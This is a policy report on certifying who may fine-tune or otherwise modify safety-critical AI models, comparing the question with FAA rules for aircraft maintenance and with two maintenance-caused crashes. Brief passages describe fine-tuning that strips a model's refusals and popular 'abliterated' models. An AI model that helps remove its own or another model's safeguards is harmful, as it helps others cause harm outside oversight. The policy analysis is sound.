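# Certifying who may modify or fine-tune safety-critical AI models

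## Changing a model's weights, and what a certificate could cover

Modifying an AI model means changing it after its original developer has finished training it. Hospitals, software companies, universities and hobbyists do this routinely, usually to make a general model better at a particular task. Modification can also weaken the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from causing or assisting harm, and researchers have repeatedly shown in experiments that this takes little effort. Regulators therefore face the question of whether the law should allow only certified parties who follow checked procedures to change deployed frontier models, the most capable models of their day. A certified party is a person or organisation that an authority has approved to do a defined kind of work.

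Aviation and the US Navy's submarine programme have long had rules about who may work on their machines. Repairing an airliner and returning it to service requires approved people, approved instructions, records and a signature. Whether a similar system could work for AI depends a good deal on what people do when they modify a model.

### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

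Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training sets them. The developer feeds in examples, measures how badly the model's predictions miss (the "loss", L), and shifts every weight slightly in whatever direction makes the miss smaller. One step of training is

w′ = w − η∇L(w)

where w is the full list of weights, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss for each of them, and η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. Training a frontier model from scratch means repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning repeats the same step on new data, starting from a finished model, and a few hundred examples may be enough to change how the model behaves.

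Original developers instil much of a model's good behaviour the same way, by training it on examples of refusing dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and a regulator cannot order modifiers to leave a separate safety section of the model alone, because there isn't one. Some safeguards are outside the weights, such as filters that scan questions and answers on the developer's servers, but these no longer apply when someone runs the weights on another machine.

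Many modifiers leave the original file unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the computer adds to the original ones when it runs the model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The modifier freezes a large grid of weights, W, and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then runs on W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are only eight numbers wide, they hold about 65,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a survey of public models, found that about half the versions of an early image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, used adapters, while modifiers of newer models such as Llama 3 overwhelmingly use them. An adapter is small enough to email and does nothing until someone attaches it to a model, and an inspector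 who examined only the base model would miss it.

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging them, to make a third model with some of the abilities of both. It needs no training. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. This changes almost every weight, though the person doing it usually wants the model's behaviour to stay the same. Anyone writing a rule about "modification" has to decide whether it covers merging and quantization.

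Who holds the weights also matters. In hosted fine-tuning, the modifier uploads examples to the original developer or a cloud company, which trains the model on its own servers. The modifier can use the new model, but the weights stay with the host. The host can turn a customer away, inspect the examples, test the new model, or switch it off later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them on their own machine, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical means of monitoring what others build from them. Leading open models trail comparable closed ones by only two to five months on some benchmarks, according to *Hugging Face报告*, a summary by the Chinese news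 site 凤凰网 (2026) of the autumn report from Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models.

### Two meanings of "safety-critical"

People use "safety-critical" of AI models in two ways that call for quite different certificates.

A model may be safety-critical because its mistakes can hurt people while it does its ordinary job. If a hospital fine-tunes a small model to turn doctors' notes into medication lists, and the new version drops a decimal point, a patient may die. This can happen without misuse, even if the model is far too weak to help anyone build a weapon. The hospital needs to know whether the model is accurate for its own patients and whether staff will notice the model's mistakes.

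A model may instead be safety-critical because of its capabilities, if it could help someone do mass harm without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Even fine-tuning such a model to write advertising copy can be dangerous, because of what else the modified model will then do for anyone who gets access to it.

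The two can coincide, as when a hospital adapts a frontier model, but a certificate designed for one purpose may be nearly useless for the other. A clinical trial of the medication tool would not test whether the model still refuses to discuss pathogens, and a test of those refusals would not catch the missing decimal point.

### Accident and intent

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, who have proposed obligations for some modifiers, observe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that a modifier can raise risk intentionally or unintentionally, either by damaging safeguards or by making the model more capable. For example, a company that improves a model's understanding of software flaws in order to fix them also makes the model more useful to attackers, even if every safeguard remains intact.

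Certification is best suited to preventing accidents, because careless modifiers want a safe model and will generally follow instructions for producing one. At present, those instructions often do not exist. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About three quarters had some safety-specific content, but much of it consisted of general warnings that the model might produce harmful output, with no details of how anyone had tested it or when its safety behaviour failed. Many models are also trained on the outputs of other models, and developers rarely disclose this in any standard form, so a modifier may be unable to tell where a model's refusal behaviour came from. These gaps make safety behaviour hard to preserve. A certified procedure could require the original developer to supply the missing information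 and the modifier to run the same safety tests before and after the work.

None of this stops someone who wants to remove the safeguards, because that person will either not apply for a certificate or lie to get one. Against deliberate misuse, a certificate is useful mainly for controlling access, which works only if something keeps uncertified people away from the weights. A hosting company can do that by checking credentials before it accepts a job, but nobody checks them when someone modifies a downloaded model on a private computer. The threat of punishment remains, and a register of certified parties makes it easier to find one who misuses a model, but both depend on somebody noticing the misuse.

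People who aren't criminals also remove models' refusals deliberately. In late October 2026, the list of 30 trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page included four with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" is the hobbyists' word for a model whose refusals someone has removed. Two of the four showed about 2.2 million and 1.7 million downloads. Some users want frank fiction, others want explicit pictures, and a security company may need a model that will discuss attack code. A scheme that treated everyone who makes such changes as an attacker would be wrong about many of them, but accepting every stated reason would stop almost nobody.

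### Five things to certify

"Certified" can apply to several different objects, and proposals for AI tend to run them together. Ordinary life has examples of each.

| What the authority certifies | Everyday example | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A driving licence | An engineer who has passed an examination in fine-tuning and safety testing |
| The organisation | A pharmacy's licence to dispense medicines | A company with adequate staff, security and records |
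| The procedure | A dairy's approved time and temperature for pasteurising milk | A set method for screening data, training, and testing before and after |
| The modified product | A van that passes inspection after its owner converts it into a camper | One particular fine-tuned model that has passed its tests |
| The checker | A laboratory accredited to test drinking water | An outside body approved to test modified models |

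A certificate could cover the engineer, the procedure or the resulting model, and each can fail independently of the others. An engineer's certificate is evidence of competence, and perhaps of a clean record, but it is poor evidence about any particular model the engineer produces. Certifying procedures has a weakness peculiar to machine learning, since the same method applied to different data yields a different model, and nobody can yet predict how a model will behave from how it was trained. That is a strong reason to test the model itself. But approval covers only the version tested, and another round of training or a new adapter creates a new version.

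What the authority should certify also depends on the possible harm. For the hospital's medication tool, the procedure and the finished product matter most; if both are sound, it matters little who made the changes. For a model whose unguarded capabilities could do mass harm, the authority would care at least as much about the organisation: who works there, whom it serves, and whether it can keep the weights from being stolen. Inspecting products would not be enough, because a saboteur would never submit one. Certifying checkers spreads the work when the authority lacks the staff or expertise to test everything, but it is only as effective as the rule requiring modifiers to use them.

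### Who the modifiers are

Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations across the world, and Williams and colleagues expect their number to grow. They also say that the original developers are unlikely to have the staff or specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every field. A law firm may want drafts in the style of its own contracts. Researchers fine-tune models to study them, or to work on proteins and drugs. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) describes governments and public institutions adapting models to local data under their own laws. Language is another motive for building outside the big laboratories. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

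Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, but that total includes original models as well as altered ones, so it can't be used as a count of altered models. Counts for particular families give a minimum. Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. It put the Qwen figure at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Together, these three add up to roughly 290,000. The Qwen count was growing by 180 to 210 a day through July, and 凤凰网 reported that it had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

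These numbers vary widely depending on the definition used. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month. Every public count omits models that companies fine-tune and keep private, as well as most hosted fine-tuning. There are probably at least several hundred thousand public derivatives, and the private total appears to be unknown.

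Very few public models find many users. According to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, Hugging Face's summer report found that 85.6% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The site had 2.96 million models at the time, so that 1.5% is about 44,000 models. An authority worried about faulty tools in wide use could concentrate on those and ignore the rest, but this approach would not prevent mass harm, for which a single copy in the wrong hands is enough.

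Some modifiers start from a model that someone else has already modified. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees through the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree began with an IBM language model and had 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants, and the tree ran to five generations. Across the site, documentation tended to get shorter from parent to child and licences looser, sometimes in breach of the parent model's terms. A certification scheme would need complete records to accompany each new version.

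The people in these chains often work outside any company. Hugging Face's spring report, drawing on *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) by Longpre and colleagues, says that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share of development fell from around 70% to 37%. Much of the independents' work is shrinking, adapting and redistributing other people's models. The chains also cross borders. Most of the very large open models that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, through fine-tuning, quantization or other changes. An American regulator could certify those modifiers but would have little power to make the original Chinese developers hand over the safety information that a careful modification needs.

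Some modifiers may be AI agents, whereas a licence for individuals assumes that a person makes the changes. 凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, a count that includes datasets and applications as well as models.

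## How aircraft maintenance is certified

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, certifies all five things that a regulator might certify for AI. It examines mechanics, inspects the companies that employ them, approves the instructions for major work, approves major changes to an aircraft's design, and sets the qualifications for the people who check the finished work.

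The U.S. rules are in several parts of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 21 covers aircraft designs, Part 43 maintenance and alteration, Part 65 mechanics, Part 145 repair companies, and Part 121 airlines. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversees a similar system, whose main rules are Part-21 for designs, Part-66 for mechanics, and Part-145 for repair companies.

### No flight without a signature

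The eCFR's *Operation after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration* is the most important rule in the American system. It prohibits anyone from operating an aircraft after such work until an authorised person has approved it for return to service, by signing a statement that it is fit to fly, and the work has been entered in the maintenance record. If the work may have appreciably changed how the aircraft flies, a qualified pilot must first fly it without passengers, check the change and log the flight. The operator can skip that flight only if ground tests or an inspection show conclusively that the handling is the same.

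*Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (Part 43 in the eCFR) requires a maintenance record entry to include a description of the work, the date it was completed, the name of the person who did it, and the signature, certificate number and certificate type of the person who approved it. The signature covers only the work in that entry, so a mechanic who signs for a new brake doesn't vouch for the engine. If the work changes the operating limits in the flight manual, the manual must be updated before anyone signs.

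These rules let the FAA regulate the use of an aircraft as well as the work done on it. Inspectors cannot watch every hangar, so an unqualified person can still unbolt a wing panel. But the aircraft cannot then lawfully fly, and a pilot who flies it anyway commits an offence separate from that of whoever did the work. Aircraft are also hard to hide, because they carry registration numbers, use airports and undergo periodic inspections. An inspector who finds an aircraft unairworthy at one of these inspections must give the owner a signed list of its defects. A dishonest owner may still get away with unrecorded work for some time, since pilots don't show anyone the maintenance log before each take-off.

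Part 43 exempts most experimental aircraft, a category that includes amateur-built ones. For other aircraft, the person authorized to do a job is often not the one authorized to approve it.

| Who | Work they may do | Work they may approve for return to service |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot who owns or operates the aircraft, outside airline and charter service | Simple tasks on a fixed list | Their own work on those tasks |
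| A mechanic | Most maintenance and alteration within the mechanic's ratings | That work, except major repairs and major alterations |
| A mechanic with an inspection authorization | The same, plus annual inspections | Also major work that follows approved data, except on aircraft in an airline's maintenance programme |
| A repairman | The tasks of one particular job | Work within that job, on the employer's behalf |
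| A repair station | Work within the company's ratings | That work, including major work that follows approved data |
| An airline | Work under its own maintenance programme | That work, including major work that follows approved data |

### Owners, mechanics and inspectors

The list of jobs an owner may do has 31 entries. A private pilot may change the tyres, spark plugs, battery and safety belts, top up the hydraulic fluid and mend the upholstery, as long as the job involves no complex assembly. An owner may also swap a radio that slides in and out of the instrument panel, but not an autopilot or a transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft to air traffic control. Some software updates don't count as maintenance under Part 43. A pilot may load a new database into the aircraft's electronics if the update is started from the flight deck, requires no tools or dismantling, and follows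 the prescribed procedure.

The owner needs a mechanic for almost all other work. An applicant for a mechanic certificate must be at least 18 and understand English, according to the FAA's *Overview of the Aviation Maintenance Profession* (2024). The certificate can carry an airframe rating, a powerplant (engine and propeller) rating, or both. An applicant must either graduate from an approved school or prove 18 months of practical experience for one rating, or 30 months for both. The FAA counts a month as 160 hours, so 30 months is 4,800 hours. Acceptable evidence includes pay receipts and work records signed by certified mechanics.

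The applicant then takes a general written test and another for each rating, followed by an oral and practical examination. The examiner randomly selects a different set of subjects for each applicant. Applicants must pass all the tests within 24 months.

Under the eCFR's *General privileges and limitations*, certified mechanics may not supervise or approve a kind of work that they have never satisfactorily done themselves. They can qualify by doing it once, either to the FAA's satisfaction or under the direct supervision of someone experienced in it. They must also understand the manufacturer's current instructions for the specific job.

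Uncertified helpers do much of the physical work. A helper may do any work that the supervising mechanic may do, if the mechanic watches closely enough to ensure its quality and is available in person for questions. But the helper may not do the inspection after a major repair or alteration.

Outside the airlines and repair stations, a mechanic with an inspection authorization usually inspects major work. Candidates must have held both the airframe and powerplant ratings for at least three years and worked actively in maintenance for the last two. They need a fixed base, suitable equipment and access to the relevant inspection data, and they must pass a 50-question multiple-choice test. Anyone who fails must wait 90 days to retake it. The eCFR's *Inspection authorization* lets the holder approve major work only if it followed technical data approved by the FAA, so the holder cannot approve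 an unusual repair just because they judge it strong enough.

A repairman certificate is much narrower, covering a particular job at a particular repair station, airline or commercial operator. The applicant needs the employer's recommendation and either 18 months' experience of that job or suitable formal training. The holder cannot use the certificate to work independently.

The European system divides the work differently, with separate Part-66 licence categories for simple line maintenance, mechanical systems, electronics and the release of a whole aircraft after heavy maintenance. Someone without relevant technical training may need five years of experience for the main mechanical or electronics licence. To sign the release of an airliner, a licensed engineer also needs authorisation from the Part-145 company responsible for the work.

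### What a repair station must show

A repair station is a business that the FAA has certified to maintain or alter aircraft or their parts. The eCFR's *Repair Stations* requires an applicant to submit an operating manual, a quality control manual, a training programme, a description of its premises and the names of its managers. The applicant must also list the items it wants to work on and the jobs it intends to contract out. It must have its staff, technical data and facilities, and usually its equipment, in place when the FAA inspects it. The FAA may reject an applicant if one of the owners or managers materially contributed to the loss of another station's certificate, which makes it harder for a business that lost its certificate to reopen under a new name.

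A repair station's certificate covers only the work in its ratings. Airframe ratings are separate for large and small aircraft and for metal and composite construction, and a limited rating can cover a single engine model. A station with the correct rating must still refuse a job if it lacks the special data or equipment the job requires.

To keep its certificate, a repair station must put one named manager in charge of compliance and calibrate the tools it uses to judge whether an item is airworthy. It must keep its manuals current and accessible to the people doing the work. When someone leaves or changes jobs, it must update its lists of supervisors, inspectors and authorised signatories within five business days. Before any item returns to service, an inspector must examine the work and find the item airworthy, and at an American station only a certified mechanic or repairman may sign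 the final release. The station must keep its maintenance records for at least two years.

The FAA may inspect the station at any time. The station must report any serious failure or defect within 96 hours of finding it, even if its own work did not cause it. An American station's certificate does not expire, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it. A foreign station's first certificate lasts about a year, and renewals may last two. For stations in countries that have a safety agreement with the United States, the FAA may rely on the local authority's findings.

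A station may also give work to an uncertified contractor, but it must remain in charge of the job and verify the result by test or inspection. The contractor must follow an equivalent quality control system and allow the FAA to observe the work. A station may not merely sign off a complete aircraft that contractors have maintained. It also may not employ a former FAA inspector to represent it before the agency if that person was directly responsible for overseeing it in the previous two years.

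### Airlines and the second pair of eyes

An airline remains primarily responsible for the condition of its aircraft even when it pays another company to maintain them. The eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* section of Part 121 requires the airline to supervise essential work and to make contractors follow the airline's own manual. The airline must also give the FAA a list of its contractors, with the address where each one works and what it does there, and update the list every month if anything changes.

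The manual must also identify required inspection items, which are jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. A qualified inspector must check each one, and may not be the person who did the job. Inspectors work in a separate unit, so a maintenance supervisor who wants the aircraft back in service cannot overrule an inspector who has rejected the work. Only the inspection unit's supervisors, or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance, can do that. The manual must also include procedures for finishing jobs interrupted by a shift change.

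Maintenance rules are stricter for two-engine aircraft on routes far from a suitable airport, because if a mechanic made the same mistake on both engines, both could fail over the ocean. Airlines must avoid working on matching critical systems during the same maintenance visit. Where they can't, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person must supervise a single technician who works on both. In either case, a qualified person must then test the result.

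Airlines must also monitor whether their maintenance programmes work. For the two-engine flights that go farthest from an airport, the airline must investigate when a type of engine shuts down in flight more than once per 50,000 engine hours, averaged over a year. This lets the FAA check results as well as paperwork. Each aircraft's records must list its major alterations and show its compliance with FAA safety orders, and an airline that sells an aircraft must give those records to the buyer.

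### Minor changes, major changes and approved data

How much scrutiny a change gets depends largely on whether it is minor or major. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Apart from some separate categories for noise and emissions, every other change is major. The person making the change has to rule out an appreciable effect before using the easier process for minor changes, even if the part is small.

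Part 43 similarly divides work on an individual aircraft into major and minor, and lists examples so that mechanics don't have to classify each job from scratch. Alterations to the wings, tail, engine mounts or control system are generally major unless the FAA's specification for the aircraft already includes them. A repair to load-bearing metal skin is major if the damage exceeds six inches in any direction.

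For ordinary maintenance, mechanics may follow the manufacturer's manual or other methods acceptable to the FAA. Major repairs and alterations must follow approved data, which are technical instructions the FAA has approved. These may come from an FAA-approved design, a safety order, or an FAA inspector's approval of an alteration to one aircraft. Mechanics therefore make few design decisions. A mechanic fitting a wing modification must follow the drawings correctly, but someone else has already determined whether the wing will bear the load.

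A type certificate is the approval of an aircraft's basic design. A company that wants to make a major change to a type whose certificate it doesn't hold must apply for a supplemental type certificate. Under the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, this consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. The applicant must provide evidence that the altered aircraft meets the applicable standards, but the rule does not require the manufacturer's consent. If the change is extensive enough, the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a full application for a new type certificate.

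An applicant for a design change must normally meet the safety standards in force on the date of application, even if the original aircraft dates from decades earlier. Exceptions cover areas the change doesn't affect, changes the FAA finds not significant, and cases where the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. The FAA also considers earlier design changes when it judges significance, which prevents a company from dividing a large redesign into a series of harmless-looking steps. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval.

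European rules put more weight on the design company's competence than US rules do. Under Part-21, an applicant for a supplemental type certificate generally must hold a design organisation approval or show its competence in another accepted way. An approved design organisation may approve minor changes itself. In the United States, a company can apply without such an approval, but its evidence for the design must still satisfy the FAA.

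### A winglet retrofit from drawing board to grounding

Winglets are upturned extensions at the tips of an aircraft's wings. They reduce drag and save fuel, but they also increase the load on the wing. Tamarack Aerospace Group, an American company, designed winglets for several models of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet made by another company. Tamarack's system, ATLAS, has surfaces near the wingtips that move in flight to reduce the extra load.

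The modification changes the wing's structure and the forces on it, so it is a major change, and Tamarack needed a supplemental type certificate (SA03842NY). The rules require an applicant to give the FAA engineering data, show how the altered aircraft and the areas affected by the change meet each relevant standard, and sign a statement of compliance. The applicant must also do its own inspections and tests and let the FAA run ground and flight tests. For winglets, the evidence must cover the wing's strength, its tendency to vibrate dangerously at speed, and the aircraft's handling, including after the moving surfaces fail.

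An owner who wants the winglets can take the jet to a repair station with a suitable airframe rating. Tamarack must give written permission to use its certificate. The station's workers install the parts according to the approved drawings, an inspector examines the work, and an authorised employee signs the release. Since this is a major alteration, the station also completes FAA Form 337. It gives one signed copy to the owner and sends another to the FAA's aircraft registry in Oklahoma City within 48 hours of approving the jet for return to service. The flight manual needs a supplement covering the new equipment. If the handling may have changed appreciably, a pilot must make the check flight before the owner may carry passengers.

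The FAA can still intervene years later through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Operators may not fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. In May 2019, the FAA issued a directive covering Citations with Tamarack's winglets, after malfunctions of the load-reducing system. Flying's *FAA Grounds Citation 525s With Tamarack Winglets* reported that the directive took effect immediately and grounded the modified jets because a malfunction could cause a total loss of control. EASA had issued a similar order the month before. The FAA replaced its directive with *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation, Inc* (2020), named after the company that now holds Cessna's type certificate.

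Another fault took longer to deal with. Tamarack told the FAA that the system could stop working without alerting the crew, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). In April 2023 the company published a service bulletin, or instructions to owners, calling for placards on the movable surfaces and a revision to the flight manual supplement. The trade publication AIN (2024) reported in March that the FAA had proposed to make the bulletin compulsory. AOPA reported that an estimated 148 jets were affected and that the placards would make a malfunction easier to see before take-off. The FAA (2024) published the final directive that September, 17 months after the bulletin. When a directive conflicts with its bulletin, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (2024) requires operators to follow the directive.

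Like Tamarack, Aviation Partners Boeing, a joint venture that makes winglets for Boeing airliners, has had approved modifications cause problems in service. On some Boeing 737s, a reinforcement that came with the winglets sat too close to a sensor in the fuel tank, according to an FAA directive (2019). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) followed the discovery of cracking on a 757 with one version of the company's winglets. Another FAA directive (2026) covered a different version, after an operator doing scheduled maintenance on a 757 found a crack in the fitting that joins Boeing's original wing to Aviation Partners Boeing's modified skin panel.

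The FAA linked fatigue cracks in the 767's wing skin to the company's winglet retrofit kit. A directive that took effect in September 2026 requires repeated inspections of the wing skin on certain 767s. It extends an earlier order to aircraft whose owners have since removed the winglets, because removing them does not undo the strain already put on the wing (FAA, 2026).

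## What aircraft maintenance certification prevents, misses and costs

Certified airlines and repair companies have caused fatal accidents while largely following the rules. Before a 1979 crash in Chicago, an airline replaced the manufacturer's procedure with a faster one of its own. Before a 2003 crash in Charlotte, a mechanic and an inspector left out part of the manufacturer's procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate airlines, examined both crashes.

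### Flight 191 and the forklift

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of American Airlines Flight 191, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, tore off as the aircraft was taking off from Chicago's O'Hare airport. The pylon, which holds the engine under the wing, and about three feet of the wing's leading edge tore off with it. The aircraft climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left and crashed 31 seconds after lift-off, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

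An airliner can normally keep flying after it loses an engine. In this case the pylon cut hydraulic lines as it broke away, and those lines kept the slats extended, the movable panels on the front of the wing that add lift at low speed. The slats on the outer left wing retracted, which raised that wing's stall speed to 159 knots. The aircraft had reached 172 knots, but the crew followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure, which called for a lower speed. They had no warning of the stall, because the lost engine had powered the warning system. According to the NTSB's *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979), several pilots who already knew what had happened to Flight 191 recovered from the roll in a simulator, but the investigators did not think it reasonable to expect the same of its crew.

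The damage occurred eight weeks earlier, when American removed the engine and pylon at its Tulsa base to replace some bearings. McDonnell Douglas's manual called for removing the engine before the pylon, but American's engineers had worked out how to lower both together on a forklift. The NTSB (1979) put the saving at about 200 hours of labour per aircraft. The engineers also had a safety reason, because the new method reduced the number of fuel, hydraulic and electrical connections that mechanics had to undo from 79 to 27.

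But the combined unit was much harder to handle. The pylon alone weighed 1,865 pounds and balanced about three feet in front of its mountings. With the engine attached, it weighed 13,477 pounds and balanced nine feet in front. A forklift driver, guided by voice or hand signals, had to position this load with very little clearance. A small mistake could push the back of the pylon into the fitting on the wing. Mechanics had also started taking out the rear bolt first because they found it easier. The engineers' written instructions did not say that the order mattered, and nobody formally told the engineers about the change.

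On the accident aircraft, the night shift removed the rear bolt and went off duty. In the morning, two mechanics saw the rear of the pylon touch bolts on the wing fitting. The crew found the engine stand misaligned, moved it about 12 inches and carried on. The inspector had no training in this job. Once the engine was back on the wing, the work cards required mechanics to check the connections and look for leaks, but not to inspect the pylon's mountings. The aircraft went back into service with a cracked flange.

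After the crash, investigators reviewed all 175 occasions on which American carriers had removed and reinstalled a DC-10 engine and pylon.

| Method | Jobs | Cases of impact damage with cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and pylon separately | 87 | 0 |
| Together, with an overhead crane | 12 | 0 |
| Together, with a forklift | 76 | 9 |

About one forklift job in eight cracked the pylon. At that rate, the 87 separate removals would have produced about ten cracks, so their having none is good evidence for the manufacturer's method. The 12 crane jobs also having none is much weaker evidence, because they would have produced only one or two cracks at that rate.

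Before the accident, Continental Airlines had cracked two pylons while using a similar forklift method. The first cracked in December 1978 and the second in February 1979, when a forklift driver lowered the front of the engine instead of raising it. Continental blamed both on maintenance errors, repaired the pylons and did not tell the FAA. The NTSB found that McDonnell Douglas had approved the first repair and described the damage in a bulletin to airlines in January 1979, without explaining how it had happened. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a later account of the accident's lessons, states instead that Continental did not tell the manufacturer. American was on the bulletin's mailing list, but the staff responsible for its pylons did not know about the bulletin.

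McDonnell Douglas also knew what American intended to do but had no authority to forbid it. Its local representative testified that the company had told American it "would not encourage this procedure", but a production manager at American remembered only a remark about clearances. In April 1977, McDonnell Douglas supplied the combined unit's centre of gravity, which American needed for the forklift.

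The FAA had authority over American but did not know about the forklift. American's certification allowed it to write its own step-by-step procedures without outside approval. The airline classed this job as minor on the work order's cover sheet, which was the only part the FAA's Tulsa office had asked to receive. The inspector there told the NTSB that he saw no reason to spend staff time on a minor repair. He learned five days after the crash that American was removing the engine and pylon together.

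Much of the FAA's scrutiny depends on whether work is minor or major, but the distinction was unclear. Continental's FAA inspector said that people had been arguing about it for 30 years, and did not consider the cracked flange a structurally significant part. An FAA team later concluded that the repairs to five damaged pylons, including Continental's two, had been major and that the airlines should have submitted them for approval. The FAA and the industry had also traditionally read the reporting rules as covering only faults that arose in service, which excluded damage that mechanics caused in a hangar.

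The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate from 6 June to 13 July 1979. It also ordered inspections of the pylon mountings and required a stall warning system with a backup. The FAA says that before the accident it had treated design approval and aircraft maintenance as largely separate matters. It later revised the rules on the maintenance instructions that manufacturers must supply, and design approval now formally covers certain vital maintenance tasks.

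American Airlines' certificate was reasonable evidence that the airline was competent in general, but no evidence that lifting six tonnes of engine and pylon with a forklift was safe. A regulator that licensed companies to fine-tune AI models and let them choose their own methods would have the same problem, unless it required closer review of new methods.

### Flight 5481 and the inspector who was also the trainer

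On 8 January 2003, Air Midwest Flight 5481, a small Beech 1900D airliner, took off from Charlotte, North Carolina, and pitched up until its nose was 54 degrees above the horizon. The pilots tried to push the nose down but could not. The aircraft lost almost all its speed, then fell and hit a hangar at the airport, killing all 21 people on board.

Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) explained that two nights before the Air Midwest crash, mechanics had adjusted the elevator cables so that the elevators could move only about seven degrees nose-down, half of what the manufacturer specified. The aircraft was also too heavy at the back, and neither fault alone would have caused the crash. Following FAA guidance, Air Midwest had calculated the aircraft's balance from average weights for passengers and bags, and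 the true figure was well outside the permitted range.

The work took place at night in Huntington, West Virginia. Air Midwest had hired Raytheon Aerospace to run the maintenance station there, and Raytheon Aerospace had hired its mechanics from another company. Air Midwest's one employee at Huntington normally worked days and was only occasionally present during the work.

The mechanic who adjusted the cables was doing this check for the first time. He found the tension too low and looked up the manufacturer's procedure for setting up the elevator controls. The manufacturer expected mechanics to do the whole procedure whenever the tension was wrong, but neither the manual nor the airline's work card made this clear. With the inspector's agreement, the mechanic did the steps that seemed relevant and skipped nine that applied. One skipped step was to calibrate the flight data recorder by moving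 the elevator to a series of positions, starting at 14 degrees nose-down. The elevator could no longer reach that position, so the mechanic would probably have discovered the fault as soon as he tried.

The elevator controls were a required inspection item, so someone other than the mechanic had to approve the work. But the inspector that night was also the mechanic's trainer, which the rules did not explicitly forbid. The inspector had helped choose which steps to skip, and so was in a poor position to notice that one of them mattered.

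The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) records that he was also training two mechanics while acting as inspector, which he had never done before, and that he examined an engine during the same shift. The shift lasted more than 15 hours, and two days earlier he had finished a 19-hour shift, but the board did not list fatigue among the causes. He had held a mechanic's certificate since 1985 but had spent about 11 of those years outside aviation maintenance, so the certificate was weak evidence of current skill. His more recent experience, about two years working on Beech 1900Ds, was probably more relevant.

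A simple test at the end would probably have exposed the mistake. In this test, one person moves the control column fully forward and back while another stands at the tail and measures how far the elevator moves. The mechanic moved the controls from the cockpit, but nobody was watching the tail. The inspector moved the elevator by hand and judged its travel to be within limits, which the NTSB later showed was impossible. The manufacturer's procedure did not call for the full test. The aircraft then made nine flights before the one that crashed.

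The station's training records were unreliable too. The inspector had signed off the mechanic as trained to adjust the rudder and aileron cables when he wasn't. The foreman's file showed that he had completed four maintenance checks in one day, although each generally takes a whole shift. The FAA had been writing to Air Midwest about its maintenance training for two years before the crash. Airlines needed the agency's formal approval for their pilot training programmes, but not for their mechanic training programmes.

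The FAA investigated the inspector, the mechanic and the foreman, and found that none of them had violated its regulations. The NTSB took a stricter view of the skipped steps, pointing out that airlines must follow their maintenance manuals and that neither the mechanic nor the inspector had authority to leave out parts of a procedure.

Their decision was probably not unusual. In a 2002 survey that the NTSB cited, 62% of mechanics said they had done a job in a way they considered better than the written method, and only 18% thought their organisation's manual described the best way to do a job. The mechanics' methods may sometimes have been better. But people who work from badly written procedures learn to rely on their own judgment, and they will then also rely on it for steps that are essential for reasons they don't know.

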